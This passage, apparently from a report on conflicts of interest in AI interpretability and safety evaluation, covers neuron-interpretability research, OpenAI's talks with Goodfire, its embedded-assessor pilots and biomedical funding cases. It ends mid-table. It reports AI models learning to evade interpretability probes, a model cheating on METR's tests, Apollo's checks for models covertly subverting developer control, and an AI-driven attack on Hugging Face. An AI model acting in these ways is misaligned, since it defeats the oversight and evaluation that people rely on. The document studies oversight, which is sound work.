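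Paulo and Belrose found that SAE features are unstable, so any list of features that a developer uses to filter training will have gaps. A model could learn the unwanted lesson through something missing from the list.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by the leader of a team at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods without promising that they are safe. The post argues that all training rewards an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and that nobody has shown that a proxy based on a model's internals is worse than one based on its answers. Internals might even reveal something answers cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. The author also doubts that critics have much to lose yet, arguing that researchers have not shown an important use for model internals apart from detecting misuse.

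The model can exploit a probe most directly when training calculates exactly which changes to the activations would lower the probe's score. If the probe supplies only a reward, the model gets less information about how to fool it. The author worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so than about freezing it, because retraining would push the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. If the probe is frozen, researchers can probably train a new one afterward and check whether the new one works. One commenter disagreed about rewards and expected a model trained that way to learn evasions that work against more probes, because it gets no information about the specific weaknesses of one.

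Those are scientific questions, and a university group without company ties could answer many of them on an open-weight model. The group would train the model against one probe, then look for the unwanted behavior with detectors it chose only after training. If new linear probes failed but more complicated ones worked, the damage would be limited. If all the detectors failed while the behavior continued, the critics would be right about that method.

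Financial interests matter when someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Another commenter on the post argued that laboratories will adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it makes models harder to interpret. If so, a company selling such a technique benefits when nobody has run the experiment. The post's author replied that this gives outsiders a reason to run it, which they could do even if Goodfire never did, and called the question a priority. That reply is sound for methods that Goodfire publishes in enough detail to copy, but it is less reassuring about work done privately for a customer.

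The commenters also disagreed about whether leading AI laboratories would become those customers. One could not see where else investors expected more than $1.2 billion of future profit to come from. The author thought selling to the laboratories was a bad plan because there were only about five possible buyers, and none would pay much more than it would cost to redo the research, perhaps $25 million at most. Companies adapting open-weight models seemed like better customers to the author, who had spoken to people at Goodfire and believed that selling to the big laboratories was not their main plan.

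The defender of this research also has a stake in it, because he or she has worked on similar methods at a company that could use them. Many of the critics have no money at stake, but they have argued for years that nobody should train on interpretability tools. They would have to change their minds in public if such training turned out to be harmless.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the main reason for building SAEs, the theory of superposition. According to this theory, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, the individual units whose activations it computes. That would explain why many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

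A layer with two neurons can store only two concepts if each gets a neuron to itself. It can store three by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by the concept's direction and discards any negative result. If only B is present, the results are 1 for B and −½ for A and C, so the layer detects only B. If A and B are both present, the results are ½ for each and −1 for C. The signals are weaker, but the layer still detects the right concepts. A person looking at the first neuron alone has more trouble identifying them, because that neuron helps represent all three. If A, B and C are unrelated, the neuron has no useful meaning, and researchers need an SAE or something like it to recover the concepts.

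Cammarata now thinks the theory of superposition is mostly wrong, although he helped make the case for it. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this for superposition. The theory requires a later part of the network to read the combination back out, but Cammarata now says that no part does. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

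Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on design faults, made worse by weak tools for looking at them. In the original model, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He trained versions with design improvements that engineers had since introduced for other reasons, keeping the size and training data the same. In these, he reports, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds. They did not mix unrelated things to save space, which superposition would have predicted.

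This is good evidence that an image model of this sort does not have to be tangled. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody has redesigned, and the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Cammarata now attributes one neuron's response to both cats and cars to a V shape that both contain. Whether the neuron detects one thing or two depends on whether it is described by that shape or by the pictures that activate it most. Saliency maps also looked convincing to people who judged them by eye, so a neuron's label needs a test that could show it is wrong.

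Cammarata finds what he calls "recursive generalization" rather than arbitrary packing. A neuron starts by detecting something simple and then extends to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

The essay gives preliminary numbers for language models. Cammarata's team examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They found one main function in roughly 90 percent of cases, two related functions in another 7 percent, and something they did not yet understand in 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its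 most generous measure.

He acknowledges that the new figures are rough. They depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as a single thing. He had removed the overall score, but put one back when early reviewers asked for a number. He describes the essay as informal and its argument as a working hypothesis.

Goodfire would benefit if the argument is right, since a company that can read models directly has a more attractive product than one that must first train an expensive second model. The argument also lowers the value of SAEs, which Goodfire's own researchers had helped develop, and contradicts some of Cammarata's best-known work. Commercial interest might explain the optimism about understanding models, but it would not lead us to expect an argument that undermines this work.

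### Testing the claim on language models

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides many of its neurons into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. All five authors, including Cammarata and McGrath, work at Goodfire.

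They first removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those experts each time the model ran. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mostly on the strongest activations. They then traced what activates each neuron and what its output affects, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons have several roles.

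The third part tests the labels, short descriptions that AI agents wrote after running experiments on each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Denver from a recipe or a contract even if the neuron responds to every western state. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. When they switched a neuron off and put the predicted values in its place, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

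Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, reported compatible findings from open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added the name John both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it supplies a name. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

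*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, the kind that had beaten SAEs. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model through further training. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. But Anthropic had also invested heavily in SAEs, and a finding that neurons can be used instead does not obviously promote that work.

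The check with the least apparent connection to any company came from a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group repeated the removal test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons in total. The other three families of conventional models showed the same pattern, with smaller increases.

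inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves something out. Goodfire's team kept 7.8 percent of the neurons in the selected experts but did not touch another expert that the model uses for every token. With that one included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. A better way of choosing them brought the share down to 12 percent.

These counts do not refute Cammarata, since a neuron can have a clear meaning even in a model that uses many of them, but they do affect how useful that clarity is. A full explanation of how the largest Gemma 3 model produced one word might have to cover 286,000 neurons. Labeling errors would also add up. If 90 percent of neurons have correct labels and the errors are independent, the chance that an explanation relying on ten neurons has all ten labels right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. inneratom-ai planned to test the 90 percent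 figure next.

How much outsiders can check depends on the model. The weights of Qwen3-32B take up 64 gigabytes and those of Tigges's model 70, so either fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and outsiders can study them without Goodfire's product or permission. Goodfire has also put the redesigned image model and an atlas of neurons online to browse. Cammarata says that results are similar for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Even one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 25 such GPUs, so far fewer universities could test his claim. Outsiders cannot test it on the most widely used commercial models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the research but regrets that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

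### How other researchers responded

The 26,000-word essay spread quickly. *MIT Technology Review* reported the reactions on October 19 under the headline "We were looking at it wrong" (summarized in *Media Monitor*, 2026). One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but three better-known researchers were much less enthusiastic.

Potts said that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Goodfire has since published its paper on language models, which addresses his first complaint better than his second. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

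Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose individual role someone can describe, whereas Hilton means understanding how a model works, which also requires knowing how millions of neurons act together. Cammarata accepted that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and said some readers had taken the claims too far.

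None of the three critics is a complete outsider. Potts studies interpretability at Stanford and had written a paper for the meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized. McGrath thanked both Potts and Nanda in February. Nanda works for a competitor of Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, and his team had released hundreds of SAEs before publishing evidence against them. The Alignment Research Center has its own approach to explaining neural networks. These friendly contacts evidently did not stop Potts or Nanda from criticizing Goodfire's most prominent claim in the press. But both have secure positions elsewhere, and a Goodfire fellow who shared their doubts would have had more to lose by expressing them.

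### Talks with OpenAI

In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the two companies discussed a purchase or a partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire has also worked inside OpenAI as an external assessor.

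The price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. It was also far above the $25 million that the Google DeepMind author had thought a laboratory might pay for this kind of research, though that author had also wondered whether one might buy the company for its people. The talks do not show that Cammarata wrote the essay to raise the price. He had been studying neurons for many months, and a company in OpenAI's situation had an obvious reason to want better tools.

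A researcher who owned 0.1 percent of Goodfire would have held shares worth $1.25 million on paper in February and $5 million at the price under discussion, ignoring dilution. By the National Academies' definition, a stake like that is a conflict of interest for anyone who publishes on whether neurons are interpretable, however honest the work. A reader of such a paper would learn that the author works at Goodfire but not how much the author could gain financially.

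A sale would also have tied people to OpenAI who had never dealt with it. Professors who write papers with Goodfire and fellows it supports would have become collaborators of OpenAI, whose models they might want to criticize. Anthropic would have made money from its rival's purchase. Goodfire's published papers and downloaded data would have remained available, but OpenAI would have decided what Goodfire's researchers released next.

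## OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors, November 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would work inside the company and assess parts of its safety research. They are Goodfire and three organizations that study whether AI models behave as their developers intend: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. None of the four is a university, but the agreements are useful to academics because Transluce and Apollo Research have described many of their terms, while contracts between professors and AI companies are rarely public. An interpretability researcher who wants to study an unreleased model can learn from these terms what a leading laboratory may ask for in return.

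### Outside testing before the agreements

OpenAI had used outside testers for years. For GPT-5, it described their work as open-ended and let them apply their own methods. But OpenAI decided which of their findings appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, surveyed companies about their safety practices, OpenAI said it reported testers' findings in the cards "where possible and relevant".

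Testers could also publish their own reports, though sometimes only with OpenAI's permission. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post, which METR disclosed at the top. The post reported that the model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. OpenAI evidently did not use its right of approval to suppress this unflattering result, but readers cannot tell whether METR softened anything to get approval.

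The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, wrote that outside assessments could build confidence in safety claims and make the methods more independent. It recommended them "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the companies.

Some assessors wanted earlier and broader access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The problem had arisen much earlier in development. Apollo Research concluded that outsiders needed the same access as employees. It carries out such evaluations, so it stood to gain from this conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and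 a test just before release will not show what happened during those months.

Anthropic had by then pledged to give outside evaluators that kind of access, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), laboratories could request redactions and would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them. OpenAI also wrote that assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions.

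### What the assessors agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the four pilots and sets out a protocol for them, covering disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The table compares the terms Transluce made public with the known terms for the others.

| Term | Transluce | Other assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Apollo Research: whether models covertly work against their developers. METR: misbehavior in one large training run. Goodfire: model internals during training |
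| Length | Six weeks from early December | Apollo Research: four months |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI supplies Apollo Research with tools and computing |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve them | Apollo Research sends a team of six |
| Contact with employees | One point of contact for disagreements | Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
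| Advance sight of the report | Yes | OpenAI's September principles allow time to fix problems before publication |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Models that may not be written about | All internal-only models | Apollo Research also gets access to some unreleased models |
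| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI can screen staff for them | OpenAI's protocol covers disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Appeals | To OpenAI's executives and a board committee | OpenAI's protocol covers dispute resolution |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organization nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. This removes the most obvious reason to please OpenAI. The free computing and the access still tie Transluce to the company, and the access is probably worth more to Transluce than a fee would be.

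A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such moves happen; Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. An assessor's employee who hopes for a job at the company has the same undeclared interest as a doctoral student who hopes for a job at a laboratory, and the delay weakens that interest.

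The scope of an assessment also determines which questions get answered. Apollo Research will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that models have not attempted this during internal use. OpenAI would like all four to be true. A problem outside these claims could go unexamined, however freely the team may report on what it does test. Apollo Research had itself recommended this design in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that assessors try to verify or refute specific safety claims, partly because established auditing in other industries works similarly. Specific claims are also harder for a company to evade than general assurances. METR has more choice, since it may set its own priorities within the training run that the agreement covers.

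Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assignment centers on interpretability, and its arrangement looks the least like an audit. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will use its own platform to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thought the arrangement resembled contract work, and OpenAI had recently considered buying Goodfire.

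Contract work can still be valuable, because a team that helps OpenAI find a fault during training may prevent more harm than one that describes the fault afterward. But readers should treat the resulting papers differently. If Goodfire reports that its tools found ten faults in an OpenAI model, it is judging its own tools on a customer's system, and nobody else can repeat the work. A professor with a similar arrangement would be in the same position, even without shares in either company.

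### An unfavorable finding under Transluce's terms

These terms could affect what the public learns. Suppose Transluce runs one of OpenAI's tests for deception on 100 deceptive answers from a released model and 100 from an internal-only model. The test misses 20 from the released model and 45 from the internal one. Both results would be unwelcome to OpenAI, but the second would be much worse because it concerns a newer model.

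OpenAI has influence over an assessment before there are any findings. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A conflict check is reasonable, since an assessor might own shares in a competitor. But if OpenAI defined conflicts broadly, it could also turn away a vocal critic who knew where to look for problems.

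Next, the team would want to know why the test does so badly on the newer model. It might ask for the model's activations, or for data from an earlier stage of training. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI declines, the team still has its finding but can't explain it. Transluce is allowed to tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. This is a safeguard because a company that refuses a reasonable request must expect the public to learn about it.

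Transluce then cannot publish the more serious result, because it is banned from writing about internal-only models. It can report that the test missed 20 of 100 deceptive answers, and readers will probably conclude that the test works fairly well. Transluce can remind them that its public conclusions rest only on released models. It is less clear whether it could add that the results would look worse if internal-only models were included, because that would reveal a result about one of those models. Its announcement also doesn't make clear whether it could publish the figure of 45 if OpenAI released the newer model a few months later.

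OpenAI also receives the report before publication and may request redactions. It might ask Transluce to remove the test questions because future models could learn to recognize them. That would be a good reason, but readers could then not check whether the 20 answers were deceptive. Transluce has editorial control over the report, and the word "request" suggests that it could refuse. But Transluce warns that redactions could prevent it from sharing all the evidence for its claims, so it evidently expects to accept some.

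If Transluce objects, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also go directly to the committee if the other routes fail. Transluce's announcement gives no time limit for any of these steps. OpenAI's protocol does provide for "responsible disclosure periods", a practice from computer security in which researchers tell a company about a flaw and wait for it to fix the flaw before publishing it. Waiting makes sense when criminals could exploit the information, but it makes less sense when the finding is that a test gives too much reassurance, because people may be relying on the test in the meantime.

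The committee receives the complete report, including the figure of 45. It could ask OpenAI to improve the test or delay a release, and the public might never know why. The committee's members sit on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, so it is an internal check, although Transluce describes it as independent. Outsiders would need another way to learn whether the committee had acted.

The two organizations intend to conduct a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce also hopes to place evaluators in other AI companies. An assessor that contests every redaction keeps all its rights under the current agreement but may find the next agreement harder to negotiate. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has threatened this. Any researcher who needs a company's permission for the next project faces the same pressure, whether or not the company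 makes any threat.

### Redactions and conversations at Apollo Research

Apollo Research has additional protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo Research may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot.

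The rule is good but hard to enforce. Almost everything an assessor sees inside a laboratory is confidential, so a company that dislikes a finding can usually give a legitimate reason for removing the evidence. To help readers judge whether this is happening, the assessor could publish the number of redactions requested for favorable and unfavorable conclusions, which would not reveal any secrets. If OpenAI asked to remove the evidence behind eight of ten unfavorable conclusions but only two of ten favorable ones, readers would have reason to be suspicious. The difference would not prove bad faith, because a description of a weakness often contains more sensitive detail than a statement that everything worked.

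Apollo Research also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo Research can report the gap if it finds it in the system's records. If it has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

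There is a case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken. They might, for example, remember two days as two weeks. A careful assessor would look for a second source anyway. But OpenAI controls both the official confirmation and most of the records that could replace it. An academic who interviews a company's engineers and publishes without such an agreement can at least decide alone whether the evidence is good enough.

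### The promise of "employee-like" access

Critics mainly objected that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

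The missing messages matter because assessors can request only the documents they know about. An assessor might learn from a chance remark on Slack that an engineer doubted a test, or that someone had run a better one and filed away the results. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews, which help outsiders notice what they have missed.

In October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Before the November announcement, they wrote a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urging the company to keep Altman's promise. They said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit outside auditors. They also wrote that they had acted within the norms of the time and that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. After the announcement, Korbak called the promise "an awkward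 overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

All three had a personal grievance, and two had close links to the assessors. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their account of why OpenAI dismissed them is therefore one side of a dispute. Their concern about employees' fear still matters, because fear affects how much any interview can reveal. An engineer who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with outsiders may say very little to an assessor, even one OpenAI has approved.

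The assessors themselves confirm the main complaint. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported that Apollo Research considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The original announcement had described four areas, from training to internal use. EconoTimes gives few details of how the assignment narrowed. If the report is accurate, Apollo used its right to describe its conditions within three weeks of announcing the pilot, although it had worked with OpenAI before and presumably wants to again.

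OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the models and tools that mattered most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made in September.

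Caution about access is understandable, because an outside assessor who leaks a trade secret has less to lose than an employee, who can lose a salary and shares as well as face a lawsuit. OpenAI also gave this access before any law required it. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and hoped the pilots would lead to something better, but insisted that they did not meet the pledge made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His view seems fair, since a lack of standards could make the first agreements uneven but does not explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had described two months earlier.

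### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce will document its working conditions in its final report using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that evaluate AI systems. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering evaluators' access, their independence from the developer and what they disclose about both. OpenAI was right that no standard existed for assessors who work inside a company, but AEF-1 already covered outside evaluations in general.

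Two assessors that used the same models under the same contract might describe their access differently, one as "extensive" and the other as "limited". If both answer the same questions about payment, review and restrictions, readers can see that the conditions were alike.

A standard like AEF-1 makes the limits on evaluators visible but doesn't remove them. In the imagined case, Transluce could follow AEF-1 and still be unable to publish the result about the internal-only model. Evaluators wrote the standard, and they benefit if companies and the public trust their work. This gives them a reason to demand enough independence to be credible, but not so much that companies stop inviting them. Nobody can force OpenAI to offer the minimum conditions, although an evaluator can refuse to work without them or say publicly which ones were missing.

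### What a university would accept

Universities have negotiated with companies over publication for much longer than AI assessors have. They usually let a company that funds research review the paper before the researchers submit it, often for 30 to 90 days. During that time, the company can point out confidential information it supplied or apply for a patent. Universities usually refuse to let the company veto the paper.

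Under its *Openness in Research* policy, Stanford generally does not take on research that requires secrecy. Research counts as secret if a sponsor can delay publication for longer than it reasonably needs to check for its own confidential information, or if the work depends so heavily on confidential data that a group member without access could not take part fully in the important thinking. Stanford makes some exceptions, and it allows a short delay so that an outside party that supplied confidential information can check that a paper does not reveal it.

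OpenAI's advance review of Transluce's report would probably pass this test if it were short. METR's June agreement would be less likely to pass, because OpenAI's staff had to approve the post as well as review it. The ban on publishing about internal-only models looks even harder to reconcile with the policy, because it has no announced end and covers results as well as the confidential material behind them. If only people OpenAI had approved could see the data, other members of a university laboratory could not take part.

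The last two problems would be serious for doctoral students. A student who spent a year on an internal-only model might have nothing to put in a thesis, because universities expect to make theses public. The student's adviser could not fully discuss the work with the rest of the group. Unlike a nonprofit with salaried staff, a student who needs publications to find a job cannot absorb a project that produces only a confidential report.

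A professor could try to avoid the university's rules by working for OpenAI as a private consultant, using the day a week that many universities allow for outside work. The university's openness policy would probably not apply in the same way, because the university would not be a party to the contract. The professor could learn a lot but might be unable to publish it, and might later hesitate to publish independent work that drew on that knowledge.

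The companies' usual programs for academics have much lighter requirements. OpenAI's credit program lets researchers publish without permission, but the credits pay only for the output of models that anyone can buy. Anthropic's pilot for research on how people use Claude gave outsiders something that only the company had, and Anthropic reviewed the resulting work on four grounds, including accuracy. In these cases, the company that supplied more sensitive material had more control over publication. Sharing secrets naturally requires some of that control, but not a review for accuracy. A university could still accept such a review if the researchers had the last word.

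### A safe harbor for independent research

Most academics will never sign an agreement like Transluce's, and many study commercial models as ordinary customers, under terms of service that forbid some of their research. A researcher who tries to get a model to produce dangerous instructions, in order to report that it can, behaves much like a customer who wants the instructions. The company may suspend the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

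In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbor would also protect those people from losing their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

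A company that picks which researchers to protect can favor friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues therefore also suggested that companies could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, decide which researchers were legitimate, or could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions. Companies might object that an outside body could approve someone only pretending to do research. The legal promise would give such a person little protection, since it would cover only good-faith work that followed the reporting rules, but the company could not take back any harmful answer the person had already gotten from a model.

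A safe harbor would do little for interpretability directly. Researchers who study downloaded models do not need an account that a company can suspend, and the proposal does not provide access to the internals of closed models. The proposal's method of choosing researchers could still improve agreements like OpenAI's. A university or a public research service could select the team and the question, and the company could object to a person only on stated grounds such as security. The company would still protect its secrets, but a known critic would have a better chance of getting access.

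## How biomedicine found and regulated conflicts of interest

Medical researchers were signing contracts like these decades before OpenAI invited outside assessors. Universities can rarely pay for large drug trials themselves. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds 70 percent of trials. Doctors, journals and regulators have therefore had to work out how to handle company funding, and researchers have had time to measure its effects.

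### Three cases behind the rules

In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, the best-selling thyroid drug, with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study, and the contract barred Dong from publishing without the company's written consent. Dong found that the four drugs were equivalent. The manufacturer, by then part of Boots, said the study was badly flawed. The medical journal *JAMA* was about to print Dong's paper in early 1995 when Boots threatened legal action. The university would not defend her in court, so she withdrew the paper. *JAMA* finally published it in 1997, more than six years after the study ended. Many patients had kept paying for the expensive brand until then. A university has to refuse a sponsor's veto over publication before the study starts, because it is too late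 to negotiate once the researcher has an unwelcome result.

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, ran trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from people who need frequent transfusions. The drug's manufacturer, Apotex, supported the trials. In 1996 Olivieri concluded that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to warn them. Apotex disputed her interpretation, ended the trials and threatened to sue her if she spoke. One of her contracts gave the company control over the trial's data for a year after the trial ended. She told the patients anyway, and later reported that the drug might also damage the liver. During the dispute, the University of Toronto was discussing a large donation with Apotex.

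Other researchers disputed Olivieri's findings, and regulators in Europe and the United States eventually approved deferiprone. The case against the confidentiality clause does not depend on who was right about the drug, because patients in a trial need to hear about a possible risk while experts still disagree about it.

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a rare liver disease, which he controlled with diet and medication, and he volunteered to help test a treatment for babies with the fatal form. He died four days after being injected with the treatment. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo to develop gene therapies, and he and the university both held shares in it.

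Federal investigators found serious faults in the trial, including the team's failure to tell volunteers that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. Nobody has shown that the shares caused any of these faults, but the university that was supposed to protect the volunteers also stood to gain if the research succeeded. The 11-page consent form disclosed the financial interests in one sentence.

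### Funding and favorable results

Three cases cannot show how often funding affects what researchers report. Andreas Lundh and colleagues tried to measure this in a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. They gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and combined the results as risk ratios. A risk ratio divides how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

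The risk ratio for favorable results was 1.27 (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 out of 100 other studies favored a product, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The ratio for favorable conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), which would raise 50 out of 100 to 67. Both intervals lie above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They could not tell whether company-sponsored studies also reported fewer harms, because only four papers had examined this and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

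The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83. Lundh and colleagues concluded that company sponsorship leads to more favorable findings in ways that the standard checks miss. One of those colleagues, Lisa Bero, had joined Quinn Grundy in arguing that only financial interests should count as conflicts.

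The review's search for papers ended in 2015. *JAMA Network Open* has since published *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which compares trials funded only by companies with trials funded jointly by companies and others. The table lists it alongside two older studies summarized in *Randomised trials in context*.

| Trials | Favorable, more company funding | Favorable, less company funding | Risk ratio |
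|---|---|---|---|
| 546 registered trials of five classes of drug | 85% (industry sponsor) | 50% (government sponsor) | 1.70 |
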